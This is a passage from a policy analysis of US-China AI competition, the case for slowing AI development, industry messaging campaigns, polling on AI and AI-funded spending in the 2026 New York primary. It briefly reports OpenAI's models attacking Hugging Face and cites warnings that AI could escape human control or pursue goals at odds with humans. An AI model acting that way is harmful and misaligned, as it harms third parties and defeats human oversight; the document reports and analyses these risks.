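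Some Chinese commentators distrust even that offer. In an article on 虎嗅网, Li Yuhua compares a joint slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a famous trap in Chinese history. He argues that if the agreement relied on model tests, monitoring of computing power and outside inspectors, American industry standards could become the international rules and stop China from catching up. He adds that if China refused to join, Americans could accuse it of neglecting safety.

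But Chinese officials do take the danger seriously. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers warned about. Beijing warns in a safety framework that AI may start to accelerate its own development, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

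In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy. A few days later, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short official record of their meeting adds little detail. Amodei also welcomed White House steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents to China, though a hotline, while useful, doesn't limit anyone's training.

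Chinese developers show few signs of stopping on their own. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". In September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote that if he slacked off or sabotaged training, other companies would build the same models anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race," he concluded. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes him as adding that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. His reasoning mirrors the American argument about China, which suggests that each side refuses to slow down partly because the other does.

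The evidence therefore supports a narrow version of the premise, that China would not slow down just because American companies did. Most supporters of a pause are concerned with a different question, whether China would refuse a mutual agreement. The campaign group Pause AI, for example, primarily asks for an international treaty that China would also have to sign.

### How much time a lead can buy

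In January 2026 Amodei still considered slowing down fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). By September he thought democracies could slow down somewhat. He wrote that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have, and that Chinese projects would pull ahead if the United States slowed by more than that lead (quoted in Berkowitz).

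A made-up example shows what this concession means. Suppose the United States leads by eight months, and developers in both countries need twelve months for each step forward in capability. If American developers slow to fifteen months per step while Chinese developers continue as before, the lead shrinks by three months per step and is gone after 8 ÷ 3, or about 2.7, steps. Those steps take American developers 40 months instead of the 32 they would have needed at full speed, so the slowdown gives them eight more months for safety work, equal to the original lead.

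| Each American step now takes | Steps until the lead is gone | Time until the lead is gone | Extra time for safety work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 months | 2.7 | 40 months | 8 months |
| 18 months | 1.3 | 24 months | 8 months |
| 24 months | 0.7 | 16 months | 8 months |
| Complete halt | 0 | 8 months | 8 months |

A halt would use up the lead at once and a gentle slowdown would do so gradually, but neither would add more than eight months. With a four-month lead, every figure in the last three columns would halve. Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two", which is longer than most estimates of the lead would allow. That would require either a longer lead or an agreement with China.

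The example also shows that a slowdown need not give China the lead. American developers could slow down for a year, lose about two and a half months of an eight-month lead, and then return to full speed. But they might misjudge the size of their lead or find it politically difficult to speed up again.

It also assumes that both countries would otherwise progress at a steady rate, which is doubtful now that AI helps to build its successors. Epoch AI expects companies with more computing power to run more of the best automated researchers, so the leader could pull away even if the difference in chips stayed the same. American developers would give up that advantage if they limited automated research, and if Chinese developers automated theirs, the lead could disappear much sooner than the table suggests.

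### If Chinese developers copy American ones

The example treats Chinese progress as independent of American progress. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that what matters is how big the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

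The more Chinese developers depend on copying American work, the longer the American lead lasts during a slowdown. If they only copied, slowing American progress would slow them equally, and they would always stay eight months behind. Suppose instead that half of their speed depends on American progress. Stretching American steps from twelve months to fifteen reduces American speed by 20%, so Chinese speed falls by 10%. The lead then lasts 80 months instead of 40. In general, if a share *c* of Chinese speed depends on American progress, the lead in this example lasts 40 ÷ (1 − *c*) months.

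Nobody knows the value of *c*. Epoch AI guessed, from patchy evidence, that distillation lets a developer reach similar capabilities with several times less computing power. That helps a lot, but it is probably not enough to overcome a tenfold disadvantage. Distillation also transfers some skills much better than others, so copied models may do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere. Developers still have to run large amounts of trial-and-error training themselves.

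*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation is not the main driver of Chinese progress and that cutting it off would not stop that progress. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that Chinese developers use the strongest American models as teachers during reinforcement learning, because it would be expensive and would not help much. If either is right, *c* is smaller, but neither covers every way of copying. A developer can also learn a great deal just from seeing that a method works. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing the first one.

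Copying makes it easier to catch up than to overtake, since a developer can't copy a model that nobody has built. If China caught up, its progress might then slow. But it might also take the lead if its developers had found better methods of their own in the meantime.

### Selling chips to the competitor

Nvidia is in the most awkward position on China, because Huang opposes limits at home and says America must win, yet the company has also fought restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In 2025 it opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers serve American customers before selling scarce advanced chips to China, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. In December 2025, days after discussing export controls with Huang, Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The decision was a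 success for Nvidia, although the revenue also appealed to Trump.

Huang has argued that export controls failed because they pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips, and sales abroad also help pay for Nvidia's research. These points and his wish for the world's AI to run on American technology form a coherent policy if leading in AI means supplying the technology everyone uses.

Critics reply that Chinese developers' biggest shortage is chips. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra (2025)). According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027 (The Decoder). If that is right, China can't soon replace the chips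 that Nvidia would sell it, and Huang's worry about creating a strong competitor is premature.

Huang's two positions are hard to reconcile if leading means having the best models. Someone who thinks the United States can't risk losing a few months should be very reluctant to sell China chips, the main thing it needs to catch up. Because both positions increase chip sales, the inconsistency is a reason to doubt Nvidia's motives. It is not a reason to reject the China argument, which many people who don't sell chips also believe.

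Anthropic's position is more consistent but has its own difficulty. Export controls could lengthen the US lead enough to allow a slowdown without losing it. Amodei backs the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security bills on export controls, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But the controls also make Beijing less willing to cooperate, and the last step of Amodei's plan requires its cooperation. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

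### Whether the lead decides national security

Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Anthropic argued in a May 2026 paper that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules for AI. Neither explains how a lead of a few months would turn into lasting power.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it needs to lead in, by how much and for how long. Military power also depends on factories, energy, minerals, allies and logistics, and a country with a slightly worse model may use it more widely. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions Anthropic's assumption that the contest will be decided within about two years. If it lasts for decades, eight months at the start will matter much less.

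A short lead could be decisive if AI soon improved itself so quickly that the first country to reach some threshold could never be caught, or if a new model could disable an opponent's defences before the opponent had anything similar. These scenarios give the premise its strongest support, but they also give people the best reason to slow down, because developers would be most likely to lose control of their systems in them. Winning the race would not make a country safer if it then lost control of its AI.

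### What evidence would settle the question

There is good evidence that the United States is ahead of China in AI, but estimates of how far ahead are not well supported. There is also good evidence that Chinese developers would not stop just because American ones did. People are guessing when they say that Chinese developers would keep their full speed without a faster leader to copy, or that a lead of several months would decide national security.

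The crackdown on distillation may soon provide evidence of how much Chinese developers depend on copying American models. If American developers block distillation effectively and Chinese progress then slows sharply, Chinese developers must have depended on it heavily. If chip controls tighten at the same time, they could also explain the slowdown, so researchers would need to compare Chinese companies that had relied on American models with similar ones that hadn't.

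A trial of verification would provide the most useful evidence. The United States and China could each declare a few large data centres, let foreign inspectors check the chips and electricity use, and then try to hide a training run from them. The Chip Security bill, as introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips for export to have a way of confirming their location, which could help inspectors find undeclared sites. If the inspectors kept missing the hidden runs, opponents of a slowdown would have a strong reason to distrust any treaty. If they reliably caught them, each country could slow down without having to trust the other, and the length of the American lead would matter far less.

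## Do the messages change public opinion?

Americans are about as worried about AI as they were in 2023, despite the industry's advertising. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether people would have worried more without the advertising, so the steady level of worry does not show that it failed.

### What the campaigns tell people

Most of the documented messages come from Build American AI, the 501(c)(4) group attached to Leading the Future.

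| Campaign | Audience | Message | Cost | Who the audience could see had paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preemption, from November 2025 | Congress, and voters who might call it | One national AI policy in place of state laws | $10 million | The group, but not its donors |
| Sign-up advertisements, to March 2026 | Users of Google and Meta services | Help American AI "beat China" | $500,000–600,000 | The group, but not its donors |
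| Influencer videos, spring 2026 | Followers on Instagram and TikTok | Support American AI; later, fear China's | Offers of $5,000 per TikTok video; total unknown | Nobody, in the best-documented case |
| Data centres, from August 2026 | Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin | Build what America needs to lead in AI | Budget not public | The group, but not its donors |
| Meta's data-centre commercials, late 2025 | Television viewers | Data centres bring jobs to small towns | $6.4 million | Meta |

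The preemption campaign used the public mainly to reach Congress. It included television, digital and social media advertising, and its organisers planned 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in the first week, according to CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). Build American AI's Nathan Leamer told CNBC there was "broad public demand" for a uniform national approach. Congress refused to override the states the following month.

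The sign-up advertisements, which asked people to leave their contact details, helped produce evidence of that demand. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that they had 10–12 million views by early March 2026. Build American AI then described more than 500,000 people on its list as "grassroots" advocates. If the advertisements brought in all 500,000, each name cost $1.00 to $1.20.

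Some of those people may not have known what they were joining. One advertisement said "Congress must act now", which would appeal to someone who wants strict federal rules. But the letter the group's website provides for supporters to send to legislators says "let's clear away unnecessary regulations".

Transformer compares the list to Stand With Crypto, a group that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase set up. Few of its members became effective organisers, but politicians found it harder to dismiss the industry's demands once ordinary voters seemed to share them. A list like this can help its sponsor without changing anyone's opinion. (Transformer is sceptical of the other side's self-description too. Public First Action presents itself as fighting "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor was Anthropic.)

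The influencer campaign did try to change opinions, and it was the least open about its sponsor. On 1 April 2026, lifestyle influencer Melissa Strahle told her 1.4 million Instagram followers in a video that "we need to invest in American-made AI". She labelled the video an advertisement but didn't say who had paid for it. Wired's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI* traced the money to Build American AI. Rafael (2026), summarising Wired's findings, describes a second phase in which marketing agencies offered to pay influencers to present China's technological rise as a threat. The suggested subjects included jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

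Leaving out the sponsor probably makes the messages more persuasive. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies in September 2026. Viewers might well have discounted a cheerful video about family life if they knew that an AI investor's money had funded it.

By August 2026 Build American AI was defending data centres. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that the group had about $50 million on hand. That is close to the difference between the sum Leading the Future's network had announced and the sum in its federal filings. Build American AI planned to expand the campaign as state legislatures prepared bills for 2027. It had many people to persuade, since the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed new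 data centres in their area and only 21% supported them.

Meta advertised on the same subject in its own name. The *New York Times* reported in January 2026 on Meta's commercials, which featured Altoona, a small Iowa town with a Meta data centre. The commercials defended building data centres and did not mention a pause.

Some messages about China were addressed to the president and Congress, who heard them often whether or not the public believed them. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes companies repeating this message in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings.

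### "Doomers" and foreign agents

Opponents of a slowdown also attack the people who want one. "Doomer" is a mocking word for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. David Sacks wrote in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and Jensen Huang complained on a podcast in January 2026 about respected people who had "painted a doomer narrative". Both spoke in their own names, paid nothing for the publicity, and mostly reached people who already follow technology. The heads of Leading the Future were more formal, promising Axios they would challenge misinformation from "ideological groups trying to undermine the nation's ability to lead".

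A harsher version treats opponents as agents of China. The investor Gavin Baker, who had been fairly gentle about Amodei's motives, said on the podcast *All-In* that there might be "a CCP-funded campaign" against data centres, referring to the Chinese Communist Party. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that this idea has spread quickly among wealthy investors, though they cannot directly link the opponents of their projects to China.

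Such labels invite people to judge the speaker instead of the claim. They may work on legislators, who don't want to look like cranks, but "doomer" is an awkward insult to use on the general public. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and another 35% were somewhat concerned. Being somewhat concerned doesn't mean expecting doom, but these results suggest that most people don't find the fear ridiculous.

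### Opinion since 2023

The best series comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans nearly every year how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives these results:

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
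| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and two years before Leading the Future existed. It has changed little since, and the increase from 50% to 52% in the latest year could be due to chance.

Opinion changed more in Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University. In 2023, 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good. That share fell to 31% by 2025, but Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes then became less favorable. In 2026 the share was nearly four in ten, and nearly half among adults under 30, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. So opinion worsened during the year of the industry's largest campaigns, but only to about its 2023 level.

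Answers to one repeated poll question barely changed despite the alarming news of summer 2026. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good. In late September, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face and four chief executives had called for a slower pace, the figures were 53% and 34%. But people can think that AI is becoming more dangerous without expecting it to hurt them personally. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found quite a large political divide in September, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious.

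Long-running survey series like Pew's are rare. Our World in Data (2026) lists two recurring YouGov surveys among the few that show trends, one on job automation and one on whether robots will surpass human intelligence. Opinion on whether AI is developing too fast, the question closest to the dispute over a slowdown, is harder to track because pollsters give respondents different answer options.

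| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | Not reported |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | Not reported |

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) includes people who were not sure in its percentages. Leaving them out raises Pew's 63% to 75%. The 71% in YouGov (2026) comes from a panel that people choose to join, which makes it somewhat less reliable than a random sample. The table is therefore not good evidence of a rise in spring followed by a fall in autumn.

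The AP-NORC poll, from the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, is the most useful of the three for judging opinion after the September appeals. It surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, so Trump's opposition to a slowdown had not persuaded most of his own party.

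*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five random-sample surveys, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos, and found more people negative about AI than positive in every one. The share who were positive depended on the answers offered. Only 9% chose the positive answer in the Pew and Gallup surveys, which offered a middle option, while 34% did in Quinnipiac's March poll. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

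### How the question changes support for a pause

Americans can appear to support a pause by a large majority or to reject one, depending on the question. The polls on the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter are an early example. YouGov found that 58–61% supported a pause on some kinds of AI development and 19–23% opposed it, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Rethink Priorities, a research group, then asked a similar question but said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, where YouGov had said more than 1,000. It found 51% in support and 25% opposed. The two groups surveyed different people, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

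Offering a milder choice matters more. In September 2026, Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Many people would probably accept a pause if the only alternative were doing nothing, but prefer a slowdown when a pollster offers one.

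A supporter of a pause can therefore cite Quinnipiac's finding that 77% want AI companies to stop or slow down, and an opponent can reply that 70% did not choose to stop. Both figures are accurate, but neither measures how many people would support a particular bill, such as Bernie Sanders's, after hearing the arguments about it.

Even larger majorities support safety rules. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. Slower development is easy to accept for someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast. The same people might answer differently if the question mentioned a delayed cancer drug.

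Pollsters have asked voters to weigh caution against a risk that the industry stresses, losing ground to China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, December 2025) reported that eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But that question made people choose between caution and staying ahead, and many want both. In a March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters, described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority wanted stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive, and a majority also wanted to keep America's lead.

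When people rate goals separately, competing with China ranks fairly low. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important. The China argument seems to matter more to politicians than to most voters, though it still has a large audience in nearly half the public.

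Support for preemption also depends on wording. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), only 16% of respondents supported overriding state AI laws, making it the least popular proposal in the survey. The institute campaigns for AI safety rules, so it had reason to phrase the question unfavorably. Leamer can still be right that people want a national policy. The industry's advertisements call for a "national standard," which sounds like a new protection, whereas overriding state laws sounds like losing one.

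Researchers can avoid loaded questions by using a conjoint experiment, in which people judge imaginary policies whose features vary at random. The researchers then work out which features affect people's choices. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries. On average, people preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, government authority over private authority, and international rules over national ones. The preference for safety appeared in every country. Zuckerberg's proposal that each company set its own pace conflicts with the preference for government authority, and a treaty on slowing down fits the preference for international rules.

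### Experiments on messages

Polls can show what people think after years of hearing competing messages, but a survey experiment can isolate the effect of a single message. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, show the groups different messages, and compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, the message is the only systematic difference between the groups.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report the largest relevant experiments on catastrophic risk in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Across three experiments, 10,800 participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate effects on society, or its possible benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which worried people more throughout. *Worries about AI are usually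 complements not substitutes* draws on this result to argue that one fear about AI tends to add to others rather than replace them. If so, the industry can't expect publicity about one danger to reduce concern about another.

A message that raises concern may not get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The finding about jobs may partly explain why Build American AI's advertisements promise to keep jobs at home. But the sample, spread across several themes and demographic groups, is too small to reliably distinguish messages with similar effects.

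Real events may persuade people better than warnings from famous people. In August 2026 the research firm Engagious tried scripts about catastrophic risk on focus groups. The first script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, and participants treated the danger as conjecture. The second instead told the story of the Hugging Face attack, which had "a sizable persuasive effect", according to Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026). Focus groups are small, participants influence each other, and nothing suggests that Engagious assigned the scripts at random, so this is more a promising idea for an experiment than a measured effect. Most participants had never heard of the attack, so news that people in the industry consider a turning point may take months to affect public opinion, if it ever does.

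GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a 2018 survey, is the closest thing to a test of the industry's China message. It gave Americans different messages about an AI arms race with China. One was that the United States should invest more to stay ahead, much as the industry argues today, and it did little to change people's preferences. A message about the dangers of an arms race lowered support for more investment in military AI by 27%. But in 2018 few people had used a chatbot and hardly any politicians talked about a race, so the survey is a weak guide to the industry message's effect today.

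In a much larger experiment on jobs, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue, even though people widely expected it to transform work. They studied what people know and believe about automation, not any company's campaign. In 2025 and 2026, nobody seems to have separately tested the promise of medical benefits, which Andreessen and others put at the centre of their case. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about benefits come closest.

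None of these findings shows an effect lasting beyond the survey itself. This is a serious gap because advertisers care about what people believe weeks later, when they vote or a senator's office asks for their opinion. In 2018 the political scientist Alexander Coppock and two colleagues reported that newspaper opinion articles still had a substantial effect on readers' views after a month. But people spend several minutes reading such an article and may give an advertisement only a few seconds.

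Nobody appears to have published a randomised test of the industry's own advertisements. Build American AI may well have tested them privately, as political advertisers often do, but it has little reason to release results that would help its opponents.

### Why continued concern does not prove the messages failed

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Trends in the polls don't show whether the industry's advertisements worked, because they don't show what opinion would have been without the advertisements. Many people still conclude from the polls that the industry wasted its money.

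Polls taken before and after an advertising campaign can't show on their own whether it changed public opinion. Suppose the share of people who think AI is developing too fast rises from 60% to 64% over a year of advertising. The campaign would look like a failure, but if job losses and security incidents would otherwise have pushed the figure to 68%, it halved the increase. If they would have pushed it only to 64%, the campaign had no effect.

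For the same reason, the industry can't take credit for Pew's results staying flat since 2023. People may have made up their minds early, or good experiences with chatbots may have offset the bad news. Opponents were also advertising. Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* reports that Public First Action announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who favoured safeguards, including more than $7 million for advertisements. Comparing states would not solve the problem either, because Build American AI presumably chose Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin for political reasons. If opposition to data centres was already growing faster there, the advertisements might seem to have caused it.

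The campaigns may also have been too small to have a visible effect on a national poll. The United States has about 270 million adults, so a three-point shift in national opinion requires roughly eight million people to change their minds. Even if each of the 10–12 million views of the sign-up advertisements reached a different person, the advertisements would have had to persuade between two-thirds and four-fifths of those people. At the same price per view, $10 million would buy 170–240 million views, which is less than one per adult. Television usually costs more. National polls are therefore very weak evidence of whether these advertisements worked on the people who saw them.

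### How large a decent test would have to be

A direct test would randomly assign people to see either a real industry advertisement or something unrelated, then ask everyone AP-NORC's question about the speed of AI. Researchers might, for example, want to detect a difference between 64% answering "too fast" among people who saw the unrelated material and 61% among people who saw the advertisement.

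They first have to decide how often they can accept being wrong. The usual standard is 5% significance, meaning that if the advertisement did nothing, there would be a 5% chance of finding an effect anyway. With 80% power, they would detect a real fall of three points four times out of five. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.64 × 0.36 + 0.61 × 0.39) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,100

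The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. The middle bracket measures how much answers vary within the groups, and 0.03 is the difference the researchers want to detect. Because the formula divides by the square of that difference, halving it roughly quadruples the number of respondents needed.

| "Too fast" falls from 64% to | People needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
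| 63% | 36,400 |
| 62% | 9,100 |
| 61% | 4,100 |
| 59% | 1,500 |
| 52% | 260 |

Most studies are much smaller. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial approved by Cornell University's ethics board in June 2026, plans 1,500 participants, with 250 in each main group. On a question like this one, it could reliably detect only a change of about 12 points or more. One advertisement is very unlikely to have an effect that large, so a trial of this size could find nothing even if the advertisement worked well enough to satisfy its sponsor. Battiston and colleagues had enough participants for two groups of 4,100, but not for groups that large in each of their three countries.

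Repeating AP-NORC's poll would not be enough either. Each poll has a margin of error of 2.9 points, so the difference between two polls has a margin of about 4.1 points. A real three-point fall could easily go undetected, and even a clear fall would not show what caused it.

To learn whether the effect lasts, researchers would have to survey the same people again some weeks later. If one in three dropped out, each group would need about 6,200 people at the start. Researchers could also show a third group of the same size the advertisement with its donors' names, to test whether people react differently when they know who is paying. The three groups would total about 18,600 people, which is large for a university survey but would cost little compared with a $10 million campaign.

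## Did the election money change who was elected?

AI money may have decided a few close primaries in 2026, but there is no good evidence that it decided any race in November. In the contest where AI groups spent the most, the candidate with more of their money behind him lost.

### The model borrowed from crypto

Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future copied, raises so much money that any politician can imagine all of it being spent on their own race. It spends heavily against a few opponents and gives much smaller sums to dozens of candidates who are going to win anyway.

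Fairshake's main target in 2024 was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and distrusted crypto. White (2026) recalls in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that when Brown lost, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". That claim was hard to check. Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points on the same day and Brown lost by less than four, so Brown may have lost because of his party. But the threat of such spending can still influence other politicians if they believe it works. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

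The small sums spent on sure winners earn some goodwill from people who will vote on the industry's bills. They also raise the committee's success rate, which makes the threat look more credible. Matt Sledge, who analysed the AI networks' spending, suggested another purpose in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), which is to gain a few friends in Congress who can stop a bill, since they may be as useful to an industry as friends who can pass one.

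### The New York primary

New York's 12th Congressional District covers midtown Manhattan and the Upper East and Upper West Sides. It is so Democratic that the party's primary normally decides who represents it. When Jerry Nadler, who had served since 1992, announced his retirement, Alex Bores entered the race to replace him. Bores was a 35-year-old member of the State Assembly who had once worked for the data company Palantir.

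According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Leading the Future targeted Bores because he had sponsored the RAISE Act and pushed for a stricter version than the governor eventually signed. Bores (2026) writes that he heard in mid-November 2025 that the network had pledged "millions" against him, and that three weeks later the figure was at least $10 million. He says its founders openly said they wanted to "make an example" of him.

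Micah Lasher, another Assembly member in the race, had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supported a moratorium on building data centres. Leading the Future did not oppose him. If the network had mainly wanted to keep supporters of AI regulation out of this seat, it would have had to oppose both men.

Think Big, the network's committee for Democratic races, first ran an advertisement about AI, warning that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Its next advertisement, in January, was about immigration and accused Bores of making hundreds of thousands of dollars by building and selling technology that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used for deportations.

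Bores replied that he had never worked on Palantir's ICE contract. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reports that his campaign sent Think Big and the television stations letters demanding that they stop running the advertisement. His time at Palantir did overlap with the contract. He said he left because of the company's work with ICE, although the controversy had begun well before he resigned. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future refused to back down and told Bores to publish the full details of his work at Palantir.

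The attack was also awkward for the network, because the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of its donors. Vlasto said Lonsdale had given to the network's Republican committee, not to Think Big. Think Big spent about $120,000 on the first advertisement and $326,000 on the second, which suggests it expected Manhattan Democrats to care more about ICE than about a patchwork of state laws.

Then the other side arrived with more money.

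| Who spent | Purpose | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Think Big, part of Leading the Future | Against Bores | $8.1 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of Public First | For Bores | $13.1 million |
| Other committees focused on AI | For Bores | Nearly $6 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For Lasher | $10 million |

Published totals for the race differ because they include different groups. The $21.3 million figure covers only the two main networks. In *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, Jenkins (2026) counts nearly $19 million for Bores from three committees, which brings the total to about $27 million. One of the three, Guardrails Alliance, spent only $285,000. Most of the rest apparently came from You Can Push Back, a super PAC that campaigns mainly on AI regulation, though its funder, Chris Larsen, is a crypto billionaire.

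Lasher won on 23 June. With 87% of ballots counted, he had 40,106 votes (39.1%) to Bores's 35,822 (35%), according to *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat* (Strauss, 2026). Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came a distant third, ahead of George Conway and Nina Schwalbe. That count suggests about 118,000 people voted, so AI groups spent roughly $230 per voter. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

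### Why Bores lost

The attacks may have caused his loss. Leading the Future said it would destroy his candidacy and spent $8.1 million, and he lost by about four points. But the network did not take credit. When asked about the result, Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework for AI.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, the non-profit that OpenAI had subpoenaed, thinks the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. A poll described in Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* gives this some support. It put Bores at 20% in March, one point ahead of Lasher, after $1.95 million of attack advertising. But Public First Action, which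 was already paying to elect Bores, commissioned the poll, and a one-point lead is too small to show that he was ahead.

The poll can't measure the effect of the later advertisements, because about three-quarters of Think Big's spending came after it. And a little-known candidate who enters a race in October will usually rise in the polls by March, whether or not a super PAC attacks him. Bores did try to use the attention, thanking the super PAC in November for its "partnership" in raising the issue of AI.

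The simplest explanation is that Lasher was the stronger candidate from the start. He had worked for Nadler, Bloomberg and Governor Kathy Hochul, and all three supported him. So did much of the West Side's Democratic establishment and many of the district's political clubs, which Nichols calls influential in *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (2026). Carolyn Maloney, who used to represent much of the East Side, supported Bores. Bores also faced the attacks that front-runners usually do. The other candidates concentrated on him at a debate in early June, according to Fortune (2026).

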